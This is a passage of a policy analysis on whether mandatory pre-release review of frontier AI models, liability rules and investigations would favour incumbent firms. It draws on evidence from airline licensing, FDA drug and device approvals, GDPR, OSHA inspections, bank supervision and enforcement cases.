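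Now suppose the reviewer finishes the incumbent's model in 30 days but extends the entrant's review to 60, as the American AI Security Act would allow. The entrant releases its model on 30 April, nine days after the incumbent. The entrant releases first only if its review takes less than 21 days longer than the incumbent's. The reviewer may take longer over the entrant's model without wishing to favour anyone, because it may know the incumbent's systems better and the incumbent may know which documents to prepare.

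Queues can have the same effect. If one team needs 30 days to review each model, and an incumbent submits two updates just before 1 March, the team won't start on the entrant's model until the end of April. The incumbent may have good technical reasons for submitting its updates then, but it also gains from the entrant's wait.

Mandatory review does not always favour the largest company. A competitor that doesn't need a review, perhaps because it is abroad or below the threshold, gains an advantage over every company that has to wait for one.

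If reviews took much longer, the delay itself would matter more than the order. The American drug regulator took a median of 10.1 months to review a standard application in 2018, according to figures cited by Guha and colleagues. That is about six times as long as a typical lead in AI. The median was down from 2.8 years for applications between 1986 and 1992, but researchers have found that the regulator may have saved some of that time by relying on less evidence. Speeding up reviews can therefore help entrants but also weaken the reviews.

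### Models that anyone can download

The safety case for review before release is stronger for open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters, or weights. If a reviewer misses a danger in a closed model, the developer can withdraw the model or add safeguards. The developer of an open-weight model can't recall the copies people have downloaded, and users can often remove the safeguards with very little computing power.

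Anderljung and colleagues advise developers to withhold weights until releasing them appears sufficiently safe. If tests leave a lot of uncertainty, they suggest a monitoring period of perhaps 12 months, with limits on giving the weights to high-risk parties. A developer can't exclude those parties from a public release, so in practice it would have to wait to publish the weights. Over 12 months, at the pace Epoch AI measured, the lead could change hands about seven times.

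The cost of a review is also a special problem for a university or charity that gives its model away. It may have no revenue, so it would have to find a donor willing to pay $20 million or abandon the release. A revenue exemption would solve this, but it would also let the developer publish a model without review, and nobody can reverse that release. A computing threshold combined with free government testing would be better, although the developer would still need staff to deal with the reviewer. The law would also have to say whether someone who modifies a published model and shares the result needs another review.

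Blocking the release of an open model would affect startups as well as its developer. Startups that can't afford to train a frontier model could have built on the open one instead of buying access from an incumbent. Outside researchers would also lose a chance to find the model's flaws. If the model were released, they could warn the public about flaws they found, but a repaired version wouldn't replace the copies people had already downloaded.

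Comparing a new model with what is already available is one way to tell whether restricting it protects the public or mainly protects closed models. Anderljung and colleagues would call a capability dangerous only if access to it significantly increased the risk of harm. If an equally capable open model has been online for a year, blocking the new one would do little for safety and would protect incumbents from a cheap competitor. But if the new model is the first that can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, the same restriction could prevent a catastrophe.

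Ball thought in 2025 that the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed their added risks, but that this could change. He would let specialised private bodies write separate standards for open models. Developers who object to a restriction might challenge it in court. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment may give algorithms and their outputs some protection, but not enough to rule out regulation.

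### Making companies pay for harm

Under liability rules, developers can release models without permission but may have to compensate people their models harm. No official decides who can enter the market, so incumbents have no licensing agency to capture. A company could owe the full cost of the damage its model causes, so a small company with a safe product pays little.

This works only while the company can pay. Imagine a model with a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $50 billion in damage. The expected damage is $50 million a year. A company's expected payment is

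p × min(H, A),

where p is the probability of harm, H is the damage and A is the company's assets. With assets of $100 billion, the company expects to pay the full $50 million. With $200 million, it expects to pay only $200,000, because it would go bankrupt long before it had compensated everyone.

Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year and halves the risk. It prevents $25 million of expected damage, so it is worth buying. The large company buys it because doing so saves $25 million in expected payments. The small entrant would save only $100,000, so it doesn't buy the safeguard if it cares only about money. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. It gives the entrant an advantage, but only because its potential victims bear most of the risk.

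Compulsory insurance would remove that advantage. The insurer would have to charge at least $50 million a year to cover the expected damage, or $25 million if the company bought the safeguard. For a company with $100 million in revenue, either premium would be a greater burden than the $20 million review. If no insurer offered a policy, the company could not operate, just as if a regulator had refused it a licence. Ball notes that by the 1980s, uncertainty about liability had left American vaccine makers, day-care providers and local governments struggling to get insurance.

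Ball sees other problems with relying on lawsuits. Victims tend to sue the company with the most money, even if another is more at fault. If a startup used an Anthropic model carelessly, for example, Anthropic would be the easier target. Such lawsuits would burden incumbents more than entrants. But open-weight developers could be liable almost no matter how careful they had been, because a court could always find that a closed version would have been safer.

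Under Ball's voluntary certification scheme, certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse unless they had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. An entrant could compare the cost of certification with the risk of being sued and choose the cheaper option. But if its customers insisted on a certificate, it would have to get one in practice, even though the law didn't require it. And if the certifier was too lenient, victims would have no right to compensation from a developer that had not been properly checked.

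Ball suggests that lawmakers could limit this protection to smaller incidents, such as those with less than $500 million in property damage. Victims of larger incidents could sue, but they would still recover very little from a company with $200 million in assets.

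## Did approval and compliance rules protect incumbents in other industries?

Nobody has yet tried the American proposals for mandatory review of AI models, but airlines, drugs, medical devices and websites have long been subject to approval or compliance rules. Those rules often favoured established firms, partly because of capture and partly because of fixed costs. Officials may also deal more quickly with companies they already know.

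### Direct control of entry in air travel

The US Civil Aeronautics Board, one of Stigler's examples, controlled entry directly. Under the Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938, an airline could fly scheduled passengers between states only if it held a certificate of "public convenience and necessity". Sixteen trunk carriers, which flew the main routes between large cities, received certificates for the routes they already served. A newcomer had to prove that the public needed its service, and the incumbents could argue at the hearing that the public didn't.

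Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had admitted no new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938, and this was still true when Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act in October 1978, 40 years later. The claim depends on a narrow definition of "trunk carrier", because the board did license new airlines to serve smaller cities and others to fly charters. Some of the small-city airlines later won longer routes.

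Between 1950 and 1974 the board received 79 applications to join the scheduled domestic airline industry and granted none of them, according to a Senate subcommittee led by Edward Kennedy. Sometimes it delayed its decision. World Airways, a charter company, applied in 1967 to fly cheap scheduled services from coast to coast. The board left the application undecided for more than six years, then dismissed it because the evidence was out of date.

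Airlines that flew within a single state did not need the board's permission, so their fares offer a rough comparison. Pacific Southwest in California and Southwest in Texas often charged around half of what airlines regulated by the board charged for similar distances. Good weather and busy routes may explain some of the difference, but probably not most of it.

Fixed costs and unfamiliarity can't explain the board's record, since World Airways already had aircraft, crews and years of government contracts. There is also evidence of intent, which Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires. The airlines' trade association campaigned for the 1938 act, incumbents opposed newcomers at hearings, and most trunk carriers fought deregulation in the 1970s.

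Keeping rivals out did not make the incumbent airlines especially profitable. The Civil Aeronautics Board also controlled fares, so airlines competed by adding flights and improving meals, and often flew with about half their seats empty. The arrangement ended soon after Senator Edward Kennedy's hearings in 1975 made high fares a public issue, much as Weingast's model of reversible capture would predict.

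### How a neutral regulator can favour firms it knows

In the United States, a company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The FDA has tended to approve large companies' drugs faster, and many economists took this as a sign of capture. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) uses a mathematical model to show that the same pattern can appear when no company has any political influence. The officials in the model care only about their reputation for protecting the public and pressure from patients who want treatment.

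They begin each review with an estimate of the drug's danger and revise it as evidence arrives. Their remaining uncertainty after a review of length t is

S(t) = 1 / (1/V + t/σ²),

where V is their uncertainty at the start and σ² measures how noisy the evidence is. Carpenter assumes that approval is irreversible, because recalling a harmful drug would not repair the agency's reputation. Officials therefore have a reason to wait even when a drug already looks good enough. They approve it once its estimated danger falls to

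δA − W(t),

where A is the political benefit of approval, δ is the rate at which officials discount the future, and W(t) is an allowance for the value of waiting. W(t) shrinks as officials learn more, so they demand a lower estimate of danger early in a review than late in it.

Some of the initial uncertainty concerns the drug, and some concerns the company, which may be more or less careful than average. Suppose each part equals 1, so that V is 2 for an unknown company. In Carpenter's formula, four approved products cut the uncertainty about a company to one-fifth, which brings V down to 1.2. If σ² is 10 and time is in months, the unknown company needs

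10 × (1/1.2 − 1/2) ≈ 3.3 months

of extra evidence before officials are equally sure about its drug. This isn't a forecast of the approval date, which also depends on what the evidence shows, but it explains why familiar companies tend to finish first.

If the review is fairly short, a company that officials know to be slightly careless may be approved faster than one they know nothing about. In a long review, the benefit of familiarity fades sooner than the damage from the company's poor safety record.

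Carpenter's second mechanism favours whichever company treats a disease first. If 100,000 people have a disease and each new drug cures 60 per cent of those it reaches, the first drug helps 60,000 people. The second helps only 24,000 of the remaining 40,000, so fewer patients press for its approval. Even if the second drug cured 80 per cent, it would help only 32,000, and officials would have less reason to hurry than they had with the first. A second drug has the advantage only if it is a big enough improvement. If the first cured 10 per cent and the second 90 per cent, the first would help 10,000 people and the second 81,000.

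This mechanism depends on patients losing interest in politics once they have a tolerable treatment. Carpenter defends this assumption with the history of AIDS drugs. Activists put heavy pressure on the FDA to approve treatments, but when they objected to the price of AZT, the first AIDS drug, they protested on Wall Street. Large companies benefit from early entry because they can more easily afford to be first, and because a company working on many diseases has more chances to be first.

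The model takes the flow of applications as given, although a strict agency discourages companies from applying. It also assumes that the agency retains everything it learns, although experienced reviewers leave and take their knowledge with them. Its main limit is that it does not settle whether the FDA was captured. It shows only that faster approval for large firms is insufficient evidence of capture.

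### What the drug records show

If familiarity explains large firms' advantage, that advantage should shrink once researchers account for how many drugs each firm has submitted before. Capture would instead predict a larger advantage for firms that spend more on lobbying and have stronger political connections.

A working paper by Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004), *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, tested both predictions on 766 new drugs submitted between 1979 and 2000. Fifteen months after submission, the FDA had approved more than 40 per cent of the drugs from the largest companies (annual sales above $13.4 billion), but only 15 per cent of those from small ones. An increase in sales from $2.1 billion to $5.8 billion was associated with a review about two months shorter.

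When the researchers added the number of earlier submissions to their model, the estimated effect of company size fell by almost a third. A company with about six more past submissions than another could expect a review three months shorter. After also accounting for mergers, they attributed between 30 and 55 per cent of the large-firm advantage to familiarity, and as much as 70 per cent to familiarity and early entry together. They found no consistent evidence that the advantage came from political clout, which they measured by lobbying budgets, the age of the company and whether it was American. An earlier study by the economist Mary Olson found that foreign companies, which can't legally contribute to American campaigns, received faster approvals.

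These results weaken the case for capture but don't settle it. The lobbying figures came from 1997 and 1998, and the researchers used them as a proxy for earlier years. The number of past submissions is also an ambiguous measure, because a company that has applied 20 times is better known to the FDA but also knows better how to write an application. The FDA could reduce the first advantage by having reviewers spend more time with newcomers, and the second by writing clearer instructions.

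Olson later found that the large-firm advantage had disappeared, but Carpenter and his colleagues found it almost unchanged after 1992. Part of the disagreement may come from which drugs the researchers counted. Most studies cover only drugs that the FDA eventually approved. In the working paper, including the unapproved drugs roughly doubled the coefficient on company size.

*Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (Carpenter, Moffitt and colleagues, 2010) examined 1,080 new drugs that companies submitted to the FDA between 1950 and 2006 and that the agency later approved. Later entrants to a disease market waited longer for approval. An increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of a drug's order of entry was associated with an additional wait of 3.6 months. Because the measure is logarithmic, moving from first to second has the same estimated effect as moving from second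 to fourth.

This pattern depended heavily on characteristics of the disease but not on those of the company, which fits an explanation based on patient pressure better than one based on political favours to producers. The pattern grew stronger after 1962, when Congress began to require proof that drugs worked, but a 1992 law on review fees did not change it. The sample leaves out unapproved drugs, so it may understate the company's role, as the working paper's results suggest.

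### Why the first medical device waits longest

Medical devices show the opposite pattern. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, compared the first high-risk device of each new type with later ones of the same type. The pioneers spent 7.2 months (34 per cent) longer in review, which implies about 28 months, compared with 21 for later devices. She roughly estimates that such a delay costs at least 7 per cent of the total expense of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

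Approval did not always protect whoever arrived first. Pioneers of a new type of medical device waited longer than later entrants, who benefited once officials had worked out what evidence to demand. Stern found that approval times had little to do with how technically novel a device was, but fell substantially once the FDA had published objective guidelines for that type of device. The main obstacle seems to have been uncertainty about what evidence the FDA would require.

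FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* quotes her explanation of the contrast with drugs, which is that drugs are relatively uniform and have been regulated for decades, while devices vary far more and have a much shorter history of oversight. In terms of Carpenter's model, evidence about the first device of a type is noisier. If the variance of the noise (σ²) doubles, officials need twice as long to become equally certain.

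The pioneer that launches the first device of a new type may be an established manufacturer, and a startup may launch the fifth. Stern's result therefore shows that review can help followers, including new companies, but not that it helps small companies in general. She also found that small companies were less likely to be pioneers, which makes sense if they can't afford the longer wait. A large company could face the pioneer's delay on one device and still have fewer small rivals in the next new market.

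### Moving established devices to a lighter category

The FDA sorts medical devices by risk. Class III devices generally need full approval based on evidence that they are safe and effective. Makers of many Class II devices have to show only that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and most Class I devices need no review before sale. The FDA has moved some types of device to a lower class, which lets researchers compare them with types whose rules stayed the same.

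Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, made this comparison with FDA records, patents and health insurance claims. After the rules became lighter, inventors produced more and better new technologies in the affected types. The increase was greatest among smaller and less experienced firms. More companies entered the market, and the prices of medical procedures fell. These changes suggest the earlier rules had protected existing manufacturers.

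Severe adverse events did not increase, and they fell for mature technologies and where manufacturers faced greater liability. Moving a device out of Class III can expose its maker to more lawsuits, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that full FDA approval blocks many claims under state law. Manufacturers may have taken more care once they lost that protection. Rogers considers the results consistent with safety standards and liability partly replacing review.

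The Cato Institute's *Regulating the Innovators*, a brief based on a 2023 version of the study, estimates that lighter rules could bring benefits of up to $55 billion a year across 2,500 types of Class II device. That figure assumes devices still subject to review would respond like those the FDA had already released. But the FDA chooses which types to release, and it has good reason to choose those it understands and considers fairly safe. In slides for a talk, Rogers himself calls the case for review before sale compelling for high-risk, radical technologies.

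Other evidence suggests that testing new devices can be worth the delay. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2015) compared the United States with the European Union, where devices faced less demanding tests. The stricter American rules made entry slower and more expensive, but doctors and patients appeared to learn valuable information from the extra testing. In the paper's model, American policy was indistinguishable from the policy with the greatest total benefit, and the EU would have gained from more testing. These findings are compatible with Rogers's, because Rogers examined devices that regulators already understood, whereas tests of a new device are meant to discover its quality.

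### Smaller suppliers under European privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, restricts how companies use personal data and allows fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It doesn't require companies to get approval before they launch a product, so any effect on competition had to come through the cost and risk of compliance.

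*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside suppliers that more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. One week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect, websites' use of these suppliers for visitors in the EU had fallen by 15 per cent. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17 per cent.

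The usual measure of market concentration, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, is the sum of the squared market shares. If three suppliers serve 60, 30 and 10 websites, the index is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. If those numbers fall to 58, 22 and 5, the total drops by 15 per cent, but the index rises by roughly 17 per cent, to about 0.54. The largest supplier has gained market share while losing two customers. A rise in concentration therefore doesn't prove that the law made the leading companies better off in absolute terms.

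Most of the increase came from suppliers that used personal data, and from the growing relative shares of companies owned by Google and Facebook. Websites can be liable for what their suppliers do with visitors' data, so they have a reason to keep the suppliers with the largest legal departments. They may also have kept the big suppliers because their services were more useful.

By the end of 2018, overall supplier use and market concentration had both returned to roughly their earlier levels, but the effect persisted in advertising, the category that regulators had examined most closely. Websites may have rushed to remove suppliers before the deadline and brought them back when few penalties followed. If so, a strictly enforced law might have had a more lasting effect.

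The results for mobile apps are more worrying. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. They concluded that GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave the store and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Because nobody can reliably predict which apps will succeed, halving the number of new ones also eliminates some that would have become popular.

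They used an economic model of the market to estimate that the law would reduce app use, and the benefit consumers get from apps, by about a third in the long run. That estimate doesn't count the value of better privacy. The long-run loss is also less well established than the sudden fall in entry, and the estimate relies on data that end less than two years after the law took effect. Much of the underlying evidence compares the same store before and after May 2018, when other things may have changed too.

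Neither study is good evidence of capture. Google and Facebook lobbied to weaken the GDPR while legislators were negotiating it, so a rise in their relative shares afterwards does not show that they wanted the law.

### Telling fixed costs, familiarity and capture apart

If the fixed cost of compliance protects incumbents, small firms should be at a disadvantage even when officials treat every applicant the same. Drug companies had to run more trials after Congress tightened the rules in 1962. Carpenter cites a study by Lacy Glenn Thomas that found that innovation fell more at small firms. Paying for small firms' tests would reduce this disadvantage, and so would removing requirements that do little for safety.

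An advantage that comes from familiarity should shrink as a newcomer submits more products. It should also benefit companies without political connections. Subsidies alone won't remove the advantage, because the newcomer is still unknown to the reviewer. Published guidelines and extra reviewers for first-time applicants would help more.

Capture should produce evidence of lobbying, objections to rivals and decisions that follow political influence, and the airline case has all three. Removing the board's power over entry worked there because separate safety inspections could do most of what its licences did. The same remedy would be harmful for drugs, where approval is itself the safety check.

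The economist Kip Viscusi, whom Carpenter quotes, described an American workplace rule that limited cotton dust. Once the large textile firms had paid to comply, they stopped asking for changes. Viscusi presumed that they now valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. If he was right, the fixed cost of complying had created a lobby for keeping the rule. But he inferred the motive from the firms' interests, and the fact that they stopped asking for changes is weak evidence of capture.

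The causes can also reinforce each other. In Carpenter's model, a company's political influence multiplies the benefit officials get from approving its product, so a well-connected company gains more from being first than an unconnected one. Even if familiarity explains half of an advantage, capture could still contribute to the other half.

### What carries over to frontier AI

The American AI Security Act contains none of the airline board's legal standards. A developer would not have to prove that the public needs another model, so incumbents would have no obvious place to argue that the market is full. A licence with a vaguer condition, such as requiring new models to serve the public interest, would be much closer to the old airline certificates, and so would a rule that let competitors take part in a developer's review.

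Fixed compliance costs would favor large AI companies too, as the earlier calculations for companies of different sizes showed. The GDPR suggests that business customers could also avoid a small developer because they doubt its compliance. If official review gives every approved model the same certificate, an unknown developer can use it to reassure customers, but if the review is secret, customers may still choose the best-known developers.

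Familiarity should matter when a few developers submit models again and again. How much it matters depends on whether officials are more uncertain about the developer or the model. In the drug example both uncertainties started at 1, and the familiar firm was 3.3 months ahead. If the uncertainty about each new product were 10 instead, with everything else the same, the difference would be

10 × (1/10.2 − 1/11) ≈ 0.07 months,

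or about two days. Because new AI models can surprise even their developers, knowing the developer may tell officials little about its next model. It would still save them time in setting up access and understanding documents, which Carpenter's formula doesn't cover.

Small differences in waiting time matter more in AI because releases are frequent. A leading AI model typically keeps its place for seven weeks. Stern's 7.2-month delay is more than four times as long, and the 3.6 months in the drug study is more than twice as long. The 30- and 60-day limits in the NSA bill would prevent delays that long, unless officials could restart the count.

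In *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, Carpenter and Ting (2007) modelled a regulator that knows less about a product than the company, which can run public experiments before applying for approval. When the experiments are short, wrongful approvals are more likely for large companies and wrongful rejections for small ones. The pattern reverses when the experiments are long. The analysis was not designed for AI, where a developer can keep many experiments private, but it suggests that hurried testing could let through an incumbent's dangerous model and block an entrant's safe one.

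Frontier AI looks more like medical devices than drugs because the tests for it are unsettled. The first developer to submit a model with a new kind of ability may wait while officials decide how to measure it, and later developers may then get through review quickly. The first developer will often be an incumbent, so early reviews could reduce its lead. Publishing the test would help all later developers, but some tests for dangerous abilities can't be published in full. If the agency shares the unpublished details only with companies it trusts, other followers lose much of the advantage that later device makers had.

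Pressure from patients speeds up approval of the first drug for a disease, but this has only a loose parallel in AI. Most users of a general-purpose model can switch to another, so they have little reason to campaign for a particular model's approval. A military agency or a large business that needs one model's special ability might press harder, which would favour the first company to offer that ability.

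Rogers's findings support exempting older, well-understood kinds of model from review, provided that developers remain liable for harm, but they don't support exempting a model because its developer is small. The device types in his study had been in use for years, whereas a startup's new frontier model might have abilities that nobody has tested.

Bias in AI reviews would also be much harder to detect with statistics. At 24 submissions a year, an AI reviewer would need 45 years to reach the 1,080 cases in the 2010 drug study, and the last models would hardly be comparable with the first. Researchers would instead have to examine individual reviews to learn when each developer submitted its model, what extra evidence officials requested, how many attempts officials made at each test, and why one review took longer than another.

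## Do investigations help or hurt the firms they examine?

An approval rule applies to every company that wants to sell a product, while an investigation singles out one or a few. The company under investigation has to pay its lawyers and any fine, and its managers spend time responding. It may also lose customers, investors or staff who no longer trust it. But investigators may find faults worth fixing. The company's position against its competitors can improve or worsen.

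An investigation can cost a company money and still benefit it by weakening a competitor. Suppose an inquiry costs two software firms $20 million each. As with the fixed cost of a mandatory review, the smaller firm is less able to absorb this, and it cancels its next product. If the larger firm then gains $100 million of the smaller firm's sales and keeps a quarter as profit, it earns $25 million and ends up $5 million ahead after the cost of the inquiry.

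Companies that expect an inquiry to harm them have a reason to weaken it. Companies that expect to gain may cooperate eagerly or ask the agency to investigate a competitor.

### Reading the effect from a share price

Economists often estimate the damage to a company with an event study, which measures how much its share price moved on the day of some news, beyond what they would have expected anyway:

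abnormal return = actual return − predicted return.

If a company's share price falls 7 per cent when news of an investigation breaks, and a 1 per cent drop would have been expected from the market's fall that day, the abnormal return is −7 − (−1) = −6 per cent. For a $50 billion company, that is a $3 billion loss to shareholders.

The method works only for companies with traded shares, and it measures only the effects that investors haven't already priced in. If investors thought an investigation was 80 per cent likely and expected it to cost the company $10 billion, its market value would already have fallen by $8 billion, and the announcement would remove only the remaining $2 billion. An announcement may also reveal both a company's misconduct and the agency's response, and the change in share price doesn't separate their effects. Shareholders' losses also don't measure the public's losses,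 because the price could fall when the company has to give up a profitable but dangerous practice.

### Why agencies' choice of targets distorts comparisons

Agencies rarely choose their targets by chance, so comparing investigated companies with others can mislead us about an investigation's effects. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, avoided much of this problem by studying workplaces that California's safety agency had picked at random for inspection. In testimony to Congress about the study, Levine (2012) explained how other comparisons go wrong.

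Inspectors often visit a workplace because of an accident or a complaint. Inspected workplaces therefore tend to have more injuries than others, which can make inspections look useless or even harmful. Comparing the same workplace before and after an inspection can make inspections look more effective than they are. A factory that averages 10 injuries a year might have 16 in a bad year, be inspected, and return to 10 the next year. That is a fall of 37.5 per cent, but it would probably have happened without the inspection.

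Inspections can also change how many injuries firms record. In the late 1980s, the federal workplace regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping. Reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants then more than doubled. Levine's team used workers' compensation claims instead, because an inspection doesn't change a firm's incentive to record those. An investigation of an AI developer could similarly make incidents seem more frequent if the developer began logging ones it had previously ignored.

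Voluntary programmes are hard to evaluate for a similar reason. OSHA has one that admits only workplaces with below-average injury rates, so its members would look safer even if membership had no effect. If the most careful AI developers are the most likely to volunteer for government tests, a good safety record among volunteers won't show that the tests helped.

### What workplace inspections did

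The Californian study covered 1996 to 2006 and matched 409 randomly inspected firms with 409 similar uninspected ones. All were single-site firms in dangerous industries. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.4 per cent relative to the comparison firms (95 per cent confidence interval 2.1 to 17.7 per cent), and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers examined.

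Inspected firms suffered no measurable commercial harm. By 2006, 4.4 per cent had closed, compared with 5.6 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The estimated effect on employment was between a 0.5 per cent fall and a 5.8 per cent rise. The estimate for sales was much less precise, ranging from a fall of 8.4 per cent to a rise of 8.8 per cent, so a meaningful loss for some firms remains possible.

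The savings are also uncertain. The average firm in the sample had workers' compensation costs of about $25,000 a year, so a 26 per cent reduction would save roughly $33,000 over five years. Levine estimated that employers and their insurers saved between $98,000 and $197,000 per inspection. Most of that estimate comes from an insurer's survey of executives, who thought that each dollar of direct injury costs led to another $2 to $5 in lost production and other indirect costs.

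A Department of Labor review rated the study's causal evidence as "moderate". The researchers did not know the full list from which the agency drew its targets, so they had to assemble the comparison group themselves.

A later study of federal inspections used a genuine lottery. According to Arnold Ventures, which funded the study, the lottery covered 13,251 hazardous workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Being selected for inspection reduced injuries that kept people off work. The reduction averaged 3 per cent over about four years, though it narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The study found no significant effect on business, good or bad. Within three years of the lottery, OSHA also inspected 24 per cent of the workplaces that had not been selected, which made the two groups more alike and probably hid part of the reduction in injuries.

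In the published version of *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9 per cent reduction. They also estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many by inspecting the workplaces where an inspection was likely to help most. An agency therefore faces a trade-off between careful targeting, which prevents more harm, and some random selection, which is the best way to learn whether inspections work.

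### Publicity about one firm changes its neighbours

In 2009 OSHA began issuing press releases about workplaces fined more than a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. It did not announce the cutoff, so employers could not easily keep their fines just below it. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) uses this cutoff to compare the effects of similar violations with and without publicity.

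The 2017 draft of *Regulation by Shaming* examines other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres of a fined firm. Later inspections of these workplaces found 0.45 fewer violations when the firm's fine was just above the cutoff for a press release than when it was just below. Because OSHA did not follow its rule consistently, crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. The effect of an actual press release was therefore about 0.45 / 0.26 = 1.7 fewer violations, a drop of 73 per cent from the average of 2.36 near firms with fines just below the cutoff.

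In the published paper, Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. Serious accidents also became less frequent. In the draft, compliance improved only where unions were strong, which suggests that employers worried about how their own workers would react to bad publicity.

The publicised firms appeared to improve too, but Johnson had few repeat inspections to study and called this result suggestive. Some lost business. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy gives the example of a flavouring manufacturer that lost Starbucks as a customer a week after OSHA publicised its violations. Competitors may have gained business, but the typical nearby firm in the same sector also had to improve its own safety.

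### Closer supervision of banks

Bank supervisors examine the same companies year after year and keep most of their criticism confidential. A bank can therefore correct a fault without the bad publicity of an OSHA press release. Supervisors spend more time on large and risky banks, which makes it hard for researchers to isolate the effect of the examinations.

Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, got around this by using the Federal Reserve's division of the United States into 12 districts. Supervisors spend more time on the largest banks in each district. A bank that ranks near the top of one district might be no bigger than a lower-ranked bank in another, so the researchers could compare similar banks that received different amounts of attention.

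In the study's 2019 revision, Hirtle and colleagues report that loans in or near default were 15 to 25 per cent less common at the top-ranked banks. If 2 per cent of a bank's loans were in trouble, a similar but more closely supervised bank would have 1.5 to 1.7 per cent in trouble. A 20 per cent increase in supervisors' hours was associated with earnings that were 9 to 10 per cent less volatile. The closely supervised banks were also less sensitive to downturns, and grew and made profits at much the same rate as the others.

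These banks were not chosen at random, and the largest bank in a district may differ from its match in ways that are hard to measure, such as facing weaker local competition. Hirtle and colleagues acknowledge that such differences might explain some of the lower risk. They also note that close supervision could fail if a bank gains influence over its supervisors and persuades them to be lenient. Their average result makes it unlikely that such leniency cancelled the benefits across the whole sample, but doesn't rule it out at particular banks.

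Other studies of bank supervision have generally found similar results. Rezende and Wu found that banks examined more often had higher profits and smaller loan losses. Two other studies found that banks took more risks and earned less after nearby supervisory offices closed. None of this research identifies exactly how supervisors help. They may strengthen the position of a bank's own risk managers, or pass on good practices they have seen at other banks.

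### The price of getting caught

Investigations that expose serious misconduct look very different. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, examined all 585 US enforcement actions for financial misrepresentation that began between 1978 and 2002. On average, a firm lost 38 per cent of its market value on the days when news about its case appeared. They divided the loss as follows:

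total loss = correction of the false accounts + legal penalties + lost reputation.

Suppose a company is worth $150 million, but false accounts have raised its market value to $165 million. At the average ratios in the study, its value would fall to about $104 million after the truth came out. Of that roughly $61 million loss, only $15 million would correct the exaggeration. About $5 million would come from fines and payments to shareholders who sued, and the remaining $41 million from lost reputation.

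Karpoff and colleagues could not observe reputational losses directly, so they added up the other two parts of the loss and attributed the rest to reputation. That remainder includes lost customers and more expensive loans, but also the cost of managers' time and better financial controls, along with any error in estimating the other two parts. Even so, regulators fined only 47 of the 585 firms, and legal penalties of all kinds averaged $23.5 million per firm, far less than the average loss of market value of around $400 million.

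Most of the losses occurred before anyone knew the size of the penalty. Shares fell by an average of 25 per cent at the first public sign of trouble, such as a corrected set of accounts or the departure of an auditor, by 14 per cent when the firm announced that it was under investigation, and by just under 5 per cent when the case was resolved.

These figures don't measure what an investigation costs an innocent company. Investors who hear of an inquiry expect the company to pay lawyers, and they also become more suspicious of it. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the agency behind most of the cases, does not announce when it drops a case, so every firm in the sample eventually faced charges. A company that investigators cleared might recover most of its loss, or even benefit from a reputation for honesty.

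### Facebook's $5 billion settlement

Share prices can be misleading, as two days in one investigation of Facebook show. In March 2018 newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, investigated whether Facebook had broken a 2012 privacy order.

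On 19 March 2018, the first trading day after the Cambridge Analytica revelations, Facebook's shares fell by 6.8 per cent and the S&P 500 index fell by 1.4 per cent. Measured against the index, the abnormal return was −5.4 per cent, a loss of about $29 billion. On 12 July 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that the FTC's commissioners had approved a $5 billion settlement, a record privacy fine. Facebook's shares rose by 1.8 per cent that day and the index by about 0.5 per cent. The abnormal return was therefore about +1.3 per cent, a gain of roughly $7 billion for shareholders.

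Facebook had told investors in April that it expected to pay between $3 billion and $5 billion, so its share price already reflected most of the penalty before the news in July. That news removed the risk of something worse, such as strict limits on how the company used data. The rise is therefore not proof that the fine was too small, although critics took it as such. It still suggests that investors did not expect the settlement to do much harm to the business. The fine equalled about 9 per cent of Facebook's 2018 revenue, and the company's revenue grew by 27 per cent in 2019.

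The FTC formally announced the settlement on 24 July. Its 20-year order required a privacy committee on Facebook's board, an outside assessor and regular certifications from the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement, partly because it left the company largely free to keep collecting and using personal data.

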